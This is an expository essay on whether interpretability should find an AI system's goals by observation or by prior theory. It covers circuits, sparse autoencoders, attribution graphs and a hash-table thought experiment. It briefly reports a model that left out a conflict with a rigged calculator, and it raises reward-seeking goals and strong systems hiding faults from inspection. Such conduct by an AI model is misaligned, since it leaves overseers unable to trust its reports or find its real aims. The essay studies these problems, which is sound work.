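# Studying neural networks by observation or by theory first: the dispute over how to find an AI system's goals

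## What is in dispute

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does, chiefly by examining the numbers inside it. A network's designers choose its general layout, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the network line by line, its designers have no code to read that would explain a particular output. Chris Olah, a founder of this line of research, often says that such systems are grown more than built, according to Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic with him.

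Safety researchers would like interpretability to show what a particular trained network is trying to achieve. Suppose a company plans to use a language model as an office assistant, and in testing the model answers politely and finishes its tasks. That record is equally consistent with a model that aims to help the people it works for and one that aims at high ratings and helps only because graders reward help. The two would presumably differ internally and behave differently in situations that the tests left out. It is also possible that neither description applies, and that the network has many habits but nothing worth calling a goal.

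Researchers disagree about how to find an AI system's goals. Some want to study the network as a biologist studies an unfamiliar organism, and work out the right concepts from what they observe. Others reply that nobody yet has a good enough theory of goals, or of minds generally, to recognize a goal in a network.

### The basic terms

Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one unit, or *neuron*, influences another. A modern language model has hundreds of billions of weights, according to TechSpot, and they stay fixed once training ends. *Activations* are the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, and they change with every input. An image network uses the same weights to process a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a car, but it produces different activations for each.

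A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents. Much of this vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which identified features with directions in the space of activations. For a group of *n* neurons with activations a₁, …, aₙ, a direction is a fixed list of multipliers d₁, …, dₙ, and the strength of the feature on a given input is the sum d₁a₁ + … + dₙaₙ. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 5, and the multipliers are 0.5, 1 and 1, the strength is 6. A direction can also pick out a single neuron, but single neurons often make poor features because many of them are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

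Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside a network and for the property in the world that the direction tracks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two meanings because they raise different questions, namely what a network represents and which internal part represents it. An investigator can identify the correct part and still misinterpret what it represents.

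A *circuit* is a set of features and the weighted connections that let them carry out a computation. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives an example from networks that classify photographs. One layer has detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes, and a later layer combines them into a detector for a dog's head.

Researchers often study features and circuits with probes and ablation. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen property from the network's activations. To build one for dogs' heads, for example, researchers record the activations for photographs with and without dogs' heads, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. *Ablation* means switching off part of the network, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero, and seeing how the output changes.

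A probe can show that a network's activations carry some information even if the network never uses it. In Olah's example, a probe at an earlier layer will detect a dog's head with high accuracy, because snout, fur and eyes together predict one, although that layer has no feature for a whole head. Ablation comes closer to showing what the network relies on.

Probes and ablation are both hard to use on the office assistant's goals. Anyone can sort photographs into dogs and other things. But to train a probe for "aims at high ratings", an investigator would need examples of networks, or of moments in one network's work, that have this aim and examples that lack it, and the dispute is about which examples belong in which group. Similarly, if ablating one part makes the assistant's answers less flattering, the investigator still has to decide whether she has removed a goal or a manner of speaking.

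### The two positions

The natural-science approach studies a trained network through observation and experiment. Olah is its best-known advocate, and he describes the work as bottom-up study of small pieces "without an a priori theory". He and his colleagues have argued since their 2020 essay that claims about small parts of a network can be as falsifiable as claims about an organism. According to Futurism, Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told *MIT Technology Review* that the work was "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics.

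Olah concedes that starting with small claims about circuits is strange for someone who cares about a large question such as safety. He defends it on the grounds that researchers are easily misled about networks. A large network contains a great deal of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis, so a researcher who starts from a hypothesis and searches downwards will usually find support for it, whether or not it is true. He gives the example of a probe that finds a dog's head one layer too early. Small, checkable claims about circuits would give the field something to fall back on when a larger claim is in doubt.

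The theory-first view is that conceptual work on agency, abstraction or mind has to come before inspection, or at least direct it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, John Wentworth (2023) wants to clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction first, so that interpretability works and keeps working outside the cases in which people tried it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses a story about an alien computer to argue that recordings from inside a brain or a machine are a poor source of new concepts, and that studying thinking itself is a more direct one.

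Both men draw on *agent foundations*, research that tries to define agents, goals and reasoning and to prove things about them, whatever the agents are made of. It usually starts from a definition in decision theory. An agent assigns a value U(o) to each possible outcome o and a probability P(o|a) to that outcome if it takes action a, and it picks the action with the largest sum of P(o|a) × U(o) over all outcomes. On this definition, the agent's goal is the function U.

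The difficulty is applying the definition to a physical thing. People's preferences, for example, concern trees and other people, which they represent as concepts, so a theory of goals needs to explain how a concept in the head corresponds to the tree outside. Another open problem is what must be true of a patch of matter for it to count as making copies of itself, as a bacterium does. Wentworth once tried a very simplified search for a model of this general sort in a real system. He took equations that biologists had fitted to the way *E. coli* bacteria steer by chemical signals, and looked for a simple probabilistic model embedded in them. The equations left the answer badly underdetermined. He concluded that the obvious definitions leave out constraints that people supply by intuition without noticing.

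Not everyone in agent foundations accepts that the concepts are missing. *We are confused about agency*, an essay from inside the field, is named after a common refrain there and gives about a 65% chance that the refrain is wrong. The essay argues that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory have already produced many shared ideas about agents. It suggests that agency may be like biological life, which has many forms and mechanisms and some common principles, but no single secret that explains it all. On this view, the remaining confusion is about specific questions, such as what it would take for one system to reliably let another correct it.

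Critics in the comments reply that biologists could have said the same of their field before Darwin, and that the decision-theoretic definition has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one exists. The disagreement is largely about whether there is a clean theory for agents with limited computing power. If there is not, the case for settling the theory before looking inside networks is much weaker, because researchers could wait indefinitely.

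### Three strengths of the theory-first claim

"You need theory first" can mean three things, some much stronger than others. People switch between these meanings, and evidence against one may not be evidence against another.

The mildest claim is that observation without theory would work, but slowly. Benson-Tilsen says that patient study of the data would succeed in the very long run, mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, observes that engineering tends to go well in fields whose foundations are already solid, and that trial and error alone does badly unless theory has first reduced the number of things to try. In the record of discovery, cases in which a theory specified a network's internal structure before anyone looked support the claim, and cases in which observers found important structure that no theorist had described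 weaken it. How much the claim matters depends on the time available, because a slow method is tolerable if AI systems stay roughly as they are but may be useless if they change faster than researchers can study them.

A stronger claim is that observation will find many features and circuits, but nobody will be able to tell which of them is a goal. The investigator of the office assistant might find the crucial circuit and conclude that it controls tone of voice. More observation may not help her. Wentworth argues that trial and error in general fixes only the faults people notice, and that a team that missed a fault in ten rounds will probably miss it in the next ten. Olah's warning partly answers this claim, since a theorist who starts with a definition runs the opposite risk of seeing a match that isn't there.

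Researchers can test the recognition claim by deliberately training a goal into a network and asking other people to find it. Success counts against the claim, but the evidence is limited because whoever planted the goal could already describe it, and the people searching have much the same vocabulary. A goal that developed unplanned during training might not fit any description they have.

The strongest claim is that observation without theory cannot succeed at all. It is the easiest to refute, because it fails if observers have clearly and correctly identified even one goal with no prior account of goals. Failed attempts cannot establish it, since the next method might do better. Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Wentworth makes this claim. Benson-Tilsen grants that observation can succeed in the long run, and Wentworth credits Olah with expecting readable structure inside networks when most people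 thought they were an inscrutable mess.

A narrower version of the impossibility claim, about the systems that matter most, is easier to defend. Wentworth expects weaker systems to be a poor guide to much stronger ones, and a strong system might deliberately hide its faults. On this view, a method could pass every test on today's networks and still fail when it mattered. Successes on small or current networks refute the general claim but only weaken this one, by an amount that depends on how similar those networks are to the stronger systems.

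### Where the positions overlap

The camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Wentworth's plan needs interpretability because, once the theory is in place, he wants to search an AI system's internal concepts for something suitable to aim the system at. He also describes an empirical route to the theory, which *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls the "mind-first prong". Researchers would train a network on images or video of the physical world, work out how it represents them, repeat this with other designs and data, and look for what stays the same. They would hope to learn how regularities in the world end up inside a network without knowing those regularities beforehand. Wentworth describes this route as wide open and less well understood than his main one, which starts from the physics of the environment.

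A researcher in Olah's tradition could take up that programme now with the tools she already has. She might want a good account of one network, while Wentworth wants laws that hold for all of them. But some interpretability researchers want laws too. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues for searching for general principles, as physics does, to complement the dissection of single models. Benson-Tilsen's alternative is itself a kind of observation. He recommends that people watch their own thinking, change it on purpose and note what happens, using the human mind as the model organism.

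The observers also rely on assumptions. Olah and his colleagues claimed that features are the basic units of a network. They called this claim speculative, but it has since guided much of what people look for. Williams and colleagues identify another assumption in much of the field, that a network has one correct division into parts, which better methods will eventually reveal. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems side by side without assuming this, and Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and intervene. Wentworth also accuses interpretability researchers of guessing at their units, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks that the system and its environment do determine the natural units, and that theory should provide a way to find them.

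Some definitions are hard to postpone on either approach. Suppose the company wants to know only whether its assistant deceives people. Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so looking for it inside a network partly means looking for intentions, and whether current models have any is controversial. Williams and colleagues do not conclude that the philosophy must be finished first, and they describe an exchange between researchers and philosophers. Early probing researchers claimed to read a language model's beliefs from its activations. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that a state which carries information is a belief only if the system uses it, and that the probes generalised badly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and changed the activations to see whether the model's answers changed to match.

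Some people who share Wentworth's aims complain that he theorises too early. One commenter on the 2025 update compares him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for leaping from a few examples to a general principle. The commenter recommends studying particular words in great detail, then similar words, and abstracting slowly. The commenter had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, so the criticism is better evidence of a disagreement about method than of a failure in the results.

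## How the natural-science approach draws concepts from a network

### Claims modelled on cell theory

In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann claimed that cells are the basic units of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block of an organism, and that new cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists still accept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. In 2020 Olah and colleagues followed Schwann's example and made three claims about neural networks, because they thought it useful to state a strong claim clearly even if it might turn out to be wrong.

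"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that a neural network is made of features joined into circuits, and that people can study both rigorously. It also claims that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks, which it calls universality. It acknowledges that its evidence for universality is anecdotal, and suggests that the research could continue without it. If universality holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it fails, they would have to pick a few important networks to study and hope that these stop changing every year.

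Olah and his co-authors also wanted a standard for judging such claims, because interpretability had none that everyone accepted. Some researchers wanted benchmarks that score interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether the methods help users. Both proposals would test whether a method is useful, but Olah and his co-authors preferred to test whether a statement about a given network is true. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and a wrong prediction is evidence against their explanation.

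Olah took the comparison with biology further in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He likened interpretability to "alien biology" and its researchers to the first anatomists, who described what they found before they had principles to organise it. He had once thought the resemblance between artificial networks and brains superficial, but he changed his mind because he kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. He also warned that the two fields differ, partly because an interpretability researcher can read every weight, and he called the essay a rough note that he might not stand by after more thought.

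None of this explains where the concepts in a claim come from. A researcher may start with a concept and confirm that it fits the network, or she may find something in the network that leads her to form a new one. Olah and his co-authors gave an example of each.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that appear to respond to curved lines and edges, each at its own orientation, though nobody trained them to do this. Sceptics suspected that such seemingly meaningful neurons really respond to texture, or to something that often accompanies the supposed feature. Olah and colleagues answered with seven arguments, which they intended as a general toolkit for any feature.

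Four of the arguments concern what makes the neurons respond. The researchers started from random noise and had a program alter the image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, and curves appeared every time. Because the program adds only what raises the activation, this is evidence that curves cause the response. Among the photographs that activated each neuron, they found good curves at the expected orientation where activation was strongest and flawed curves where it was moderate. They also drew artificial curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. Each neuron responded strongly only to curves near its expected orientation, and not to straight lines or sharp corners. Finally, they rotated photographs, and as one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation became active.

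For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly one chosen neuron had responded to them. The neuron was active in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many images that activated it weakly contained no curve that he had noticed. When the team weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling errors, because visualising what had driven the neuron revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it means the team used the neuron's own workings to correct the human labels meant to test it. The artificial drawings gave clearer results, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above average, though barely visible changes to a drawing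 could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The other three arguments come from the weights. Each curve detector receives positive weights from smaller curve detectors in the preceding layer, and these weights are arranged along a curve, so a researcher can read off a method for detecting curves. In the following layer, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected if the label is right. Lastly, the researchers replaced the learned weights with ones they set by hand, using only their understanding of the method. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) finds that the handmade neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

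I find the last argument the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, since a researcher who had misunderstood the neurons would be unlikely to build working copies of them. But

 the researchers themselves conceded that some rare second stimulus might also activate the neurons, and that they did not understand many of the smaller weights.

Olah and colleagues assumed from the start that single neurons were the right things to examine, and they took the word "curve" from ordinary language. Neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that anyone might guess a vision network would have them. The seven arguments therefore show that observers can confirm a concept they already hold.

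### A feature the researchers did not anticipate

High-low frequency detectors are the better test of whether observation can supply a concept. While working through the early layers of InceptionV1, the researchers found neurons that respond when one side of a small image patch has high spatial frequency (fine detail) and the other has low spatial frequency (smooth or blurred areas). The neurons confused them at first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in a single layer, again covering the full range of orientations.

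Many of the photographs that activated these neurons showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons also responded to changes in detail where no object ended, so the researchers chose the narrower description instead of calling them boundary detectors. They tested it with artificial images, varying the orientation of the divide and the difference in frequency between the two sides.

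The researchers then looked at how the network builds the detectors. The strongest weights into all fifteen seemed to come from the same two groups of neurons in the preceding layer. To check, the researchers used a standard technique that approximates a large table of weights as the sum of a few simple patterns, each pairing a list of neurons with a map of positions. They set the number of patterns to two but did not specify what either should contain. The neurons in one pattern respond to fine detail at any orientation, and those in the other respond to coarse detail. Each detector combines the two patterns, with one on each side of a dividing line. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help to find boundaries, and most of these respond regardless of which side is more detailed. The network apparently uses a change in focus as one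 clue that an object has ended.

Researchers discovered by observation that a network combines spatial frequency and background blur into a feature it uses to find edges. Both ingredients were familiar, because vision scientists already had the idea of spatial frequency and photographers already had a word, bokeh, for the quality of an out-of-focus background. A defender of the theory-first view could accept this and reply that people have not yet agreed on the ingredients of a goal.

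Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that animals might have similar cells. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since described something close to them. They recorded neurons in mice that were viewing photographs, trained a network to predict the responses, and used it to generate varied images that should excite each neuron. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. Many neurons had a divided field of view. One part responded to a fine texture even when it shifted, and the other responded to a fixed, coarser pattern. The division tended to line up with the edges of objects. The study was designed to map which changes in an image visual neurons tolerate, so the resemblance is suggestive but weaker evidence than a prediction made from a network and then confirmed in an animal.

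### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons make a poor starting point because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each may stand for 25 different connections. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer that detected cars cleanly, by their wheels and windows, and found that the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves space. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so later layers can usually separate the two.

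If features are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions without knowing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose on the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. It has two parts. Let **x** be the list of activations at one layer for one input. The *encoder* computes a strength for each of *m* possible features:

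fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · **x** + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned multipliers, one for each neuron, and cᵢ is a learned constant. The max sets every negative result to zero. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activations by adding up directions from a learned dictionary, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant list **b**:

**x̂** = **b** + f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make a loss small across a very large number of activations:

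L = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total strength the encoder uses, at a rate λ that the researcher chooses. The formula assumes that each direction has length 1, since otherwise tiny strengths paired with very long directions could make the penalty small.

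Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary holds three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero, and the encoder's multipliers are (1, −1) for A, (−2, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.8) for C. The three sums are −1, −2 and 5, so the strengths are 0, 0 and 5. The decoder computes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect copy. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Strengths of 3 for A and 4 for B would also give a perfect copy, but the loss would be 0.7. Training therefore favours the description that uses C alone.

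The method assumes that features are directions that add together and that only a few are active at once. Where that is false, it can give a simple but wrong answer. Suppose the photograph in the example contains two unrelated things, which the network represents separately as A and B, with strengths that happen to be 3 and 4. The activations are again (3, 4), so this autoencoder gives C, and the activations for that one input are not enough to reveal the error.

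The assumptions have led to new findings in InceptionV1. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many directions as the layer had neurons. Several of the resulting features detect curves at orientations that the ten known curve detectors did not cover. Earlier attempts to classify another neuron had failed, and the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. These are selected examples from what Gorton calls a very early report, so they do not show how often the method succeeds.

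One of Gorton's cases shows how a researcher's expectations still influence the result. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The leftover shrank and the single-curve features grew. This supports the suspicion, but someone without expectations about what a curve detector should look like would have had less reason to trust the higher penalty over the lower one.

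Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of sparse autoencoders to argue that no interpretability method is free of theory. A researcher who uses one has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, even if they think they are relying on the data alone. Popular variants of the method also assume that a feature is seldom both weak and important. The autoencoder returns only directions and strengths, so a person or another language model still has to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

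### Attribution graphs

A dictionary of features lists a network's parts but does not show how they work together to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another while a language model responded to a single prompt.

To make such a diagram, researchers first train a substitute for the model's neurons, built from sparse features like those above. They run the prompt and note which features are active. Then they calculate how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers and to the model's next word. For example, a feature with strength 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 adds 2 to the feature at the other end. To keep the calculation this simple, they hold fixed which earlier words the model draws on. They delete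 the small contributions, label the remaining features and group similar ones. Finally, they suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models, the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They found that candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A model that writes one word at a time could instead have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

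The researchers chose the word "planning" because their method shows that a feature for a word is active early and influences what follows. The word seems fair for a rhyme, where planning ahead has a clear meaning. The graph depends on every assumption behind its sparse features. It also cannot explain which earlier words the model attends to, because the method holds that choice fixed. It covers a single prompt, so a general claim about how a model writes verse needs many graphs.

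### Descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers published in May 2026, replace the dictionary with ordinary text. They too have an encoder and a decoder, but both are language models that start as copies of the model under study. The encoder, called the *verbalizer*, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The decoder, called the *reconstructor*, estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate estimate and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

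Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure an autoencoder's success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method can suggest hypotheses that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They argue that a method that only answers questions chosen in advance would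 probably not have led them to these examples, because they would not have known what to ask.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. In a description for the same rhyming couplet, they replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed its food and rhymes to match, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made the model finish the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

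The method assumes that what matters in an activation can be put into words, but not that features are sparse or linear. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked another Claude model to read passages of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on those descriptions first. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. When they skipped this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved, so accurate reconstruction alone does not yield concepts that people can read. The readable vocabulary came largely from the model that wrote the first descriptions.

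The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, the verbalizer might name a source that a passage about Korean historical records never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about a passage against its text, but not claims about the model's own reasoning, so the researchers look for support from other methods. In one test they rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, with features for numbers ending in 91 outweighing those for numbers ending in 92.

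### The conjecture that networks are understandable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that interpretability is a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal, and they call it "the strange science". Natural sciences such as physics study physical things by experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra prove theorems about abstract ones. A neural network is a mathematical function that people constructed, which suggests that its study belongs with algebra, but researchers use experiments to find out why it generalises as it does.

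Physicists observe something and then look for the mathematics that describes it, whereas interpretability researchers have the mathematics from the beginning. They can also repeat any experiment exactly and change any part of the system, but they still don't understand what it is doing. They therefore have to propose features to explain its behaviour, much as physicists proposed particles that they could not see. This supports Olah's comparison with biology and explains why perfect access to the weights has not settled the dispute over goals.

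The approach depends on people being able to understand the features it proposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the concepts a machine uses from the concepts a human understands. People can learn some of the machine's unfamiliar concepts with effort, and high-low frequency detectors seem to be an example. Others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability cannot explain it. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is their name for the conjecture that networks do not rely heavily on such concepts. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, and they leave the class of systems to be defined later. They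 say a convincing case against the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider the whole approach.

The successes so far are modest evidence for the weak form. They come mostly from the early layers of one vision network and from chosen examples in language models, and researchers are more likely to publish a feature they understand than one they tried and failed to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that variance explained might measure how much of a network people understand. The garbled runs are evidence against using that measure alone, because their reconstruction scores rose while nobody could read the descriptions.

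## Why reading a machine's memory may not reveal its algorithm

Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network might rely on concepts that people cannot learn. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worries about concepts that people could learn but would be slow to get by reading the machine's internals. He made this argument in a 2024 dialogue between two speakers, Red and Blue, in which Red gives Benson-Tilsen's own view.

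### The alien computer

Red and Blue imagine explorers who find a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation. The explorers cannot use a screen or keyboard, but they can watch the computer's memory, a large array of cells that switch between charged and uncharged in complicated but clearly structured patterns. At first Red allows them only noisy glimpses of the memory. He then lets them see all of it, and the processor too, to make the story more like interpretability.

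The computer's program relies on a data structure, a way of arranging information so that a program can use it efficiently. No human knows this data structure yet, although people could understand it and will one day invent it. The explorers want to find out how the program works, and Red argues that staring at the memory is a bad way to start.

Red's argument depends on the explorers lacking the concept. If they knew the data structure, they could look for signs of it, and if anyone else knew it, they could ask. The argument also depends on the recordings being a poor guide to the concept, even though they are complete. A recording mixes the data structure with accidents, such as which region of memory the program got that day. Red contrasts the explorers with Michael Faraday, who could handle magnets and wires and try them in different arrangements until he knew how they behaved.

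Red's last premise is that the explorers can learn the concept without studying the machine, because the concept is partly mathematical. Similarly, someone who learned addition at school understands much of what happens inside a calculator without opening one.

### The same table on two runs

Red uses the hash table, a structure that programmers do know, to illustrate the problem. A hash table lets a program find an item without searching through all the others. The program calculates a position from the item itself, stores it there, and repeats the calculation when it needs the item again.

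Suppose a table has 8 slots, numbered 0 to 7, and has to store the numbers 5, 12 and 21, which programmers would call keys. The program uses the formula

slot = ((a × key) mod 11) mod 8

where "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11, and *a* is a number from 1 to 10 that the program picks at random when it starts.

If *a* is 3, the products for keys 5, 12 and 21 are 15, 36 and 63. Dividing these by 11 leaves remainders of 4, 3 and 8, and dividing those remainders by 8 leaves 4, 3 and 0, which are the slots. If *a* is 2, the products are 10, 24 and 42, the remainders after division by 11 are 10, 2 and 9, and the slots are 2, 2 and 1, so keys 5 and 12 collide. If the program adds the keys in the order 5, 12, 21 and puts a key in the next free slot when its own is taken, key 12 ends up in slot 3.

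| | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slots 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with *a* = 3 | 21 | empty | empty | 12 | 5 | empty |
| Run with *a* = 2 | empty | 21 | 5 | 12 | empty | empty |

An observer who has never heard of hash tables can infer from these two runs that the program stores the same three numbers each time and that their positions can change. She may also notice that 12 is in slot 3 in both runs and wrongly conclude that slot 3 belongs to 12. The formula put 12 there in one run and a collision pushed it there in the other, and none of the other eight values of *a* would put it there. More runs would refute her rule without giving her a better one. She also can't tell from the final layout that a collision happened, because a displaced key looks like any other.

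An expert who knows the form of the formula and the numbers 11 and 8 can do much better with the same recordings. One snapshot is enough, because he can try all ten values of *a* and only 3 reproduces the first layout. Benson-Tilsen says an expert could sometimes do something similar with a real hash table, by looking for collisions and for the moments when the program moves everything into a larger table.

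One reader objected that the example is unfairly difficult because programmers design hash functions to be hard to reverse. Benson-Tilsen answered that he could have chosen a structure with no deliberately scrambled parts. The small formula above is easy to reverse for anyone who knows its form, so the observer struggles mainly because they don't have the idea behind it.

Computer scientists have met a more ordinary version of the explorers' problem. *Digging For Data Structures*, by Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, describes a system called Laika that finds data structures in a copy of a program's memory without labelled examples. It works because almost all programs fill their memory with many copies of a few templates. This is some evidence against Red, since nobody has to tell Laika which structures a particular program uses. But its designers already knew that programs use templates,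 and a template describes what a record contains, not the rule that decides where the record goes.

Random layouts have caused trouble in practice too. *Katana* (Franzen, Holl and colleagues, 2022) reports that work on tools for analysing snapshots of memory from Linux, a widely used operating system, had stalled. The tools could not cope with Linux's many possible configurations, or with a security measure that shuffles the layout of its data structures. *DDE* (Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos) instead tracks how a program uses its memory while it runs, and reports much more accurate results than earlier methods. An observer who can watch a program run therefore seems better placed than one who has only snapshots, and interpretability researchers can watch a network compute.

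### Why better predictions can lead away from the idea

People who study recordings tend to keep ideas that soon improve their predictions and drop those that don't. Red thinks this habit takes them further from the right idea.

An idea can be almost entirely correct about how a program works and still make no correct predictions until the last detail is right. Suppose the observer of the hash table has exactly the right formula but wrongly guesses that *a* is 4 in the first run. She predicts slots 1, 4 and 7 when the keys are in slots 4, 3 and 0, so every prediction is wrong. Her earlier rule that slot 3 belongs to 12 has been right twice, and a rule that each cell will hold whatever it held a moment ago is right nearly all the time. If she judges ideas by quick gains, she will throw out the formula and go on refining the other rules.

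Red grants that observation would eventually succeed, so his claim is about the order in which people try ideas. Someone who studied football accurately enough would eventually have to discover quantum mechanics, but nobody would recommend this as a way to learn physics.

Good prediction also does not guarantee understanding. Red points out that someone could run an automated search, find a program that predicts each state of the memory from the last, and still not know what a hash table is. *Dmitry's Koan*, an essay by the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, gives a real example, a Llama model with 80 billion weights. Statistics about runs of three or four words account for almost all of the trained model's improvement in prediction over one with random weights. Yet those statistics do not explain how the model follows an argument or answers a question. Vaintrob concludes that people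 only ever interpret a network at some chosen level of precision. If he is right, most of what safety researchers care about may lie in the small part of the improvement that the word statistics miss.

Red therefore asks for more than prediction. Someone who understands hash tables can build one from scratch without the recordings. She can use the idea elsewhere, perhaps to invent a different data structure or to recognise a hash table that looks nothing like the first. She can also teach the idea in a few paragraphs, so that another person can make the predictions too. Benson-Tilsen does not present this list as complete.

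Some interpretability work already meets this standard. Researchers replaced a network's curve detectors with weights they had set by hand, based on their own understanding of how the detectors worked. It is less clear what it would mean to rebuild an AI office assistant's goal, or how anyone would check that the rebuilt goal was the same as the original.

### Finding the idea somewhere else

Red and Blue next consider what to tell a friend, Green, who has never heard of hash tables and faces a computer that contains one. Explaining hash tables would be cheating, since nobody can give an equivalent explanation to the explorers or to people who study minds. Telling Green to try harder would be fair but wouldn't help much.

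Red argues that people invented hash tables because they were trying to make computers do useful work. So he would tell Green to program a computer until it is very useful to a large business or a scientific project. Eventually Green would need, say, to run a slow calculation on a long list with many duplicates, and would want a quick way to check whether the answer was already stored. That could easily lead Green to something like a hash table.

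Blue points out a loophole, which is that Green could run an automated search that finds a useful program and never learn that the program contains a hash table. Companies make neural networks in roughly this way. Red accepts the point and says that Green also needs some taste in judging whether the resulting concepts are satisfactory.

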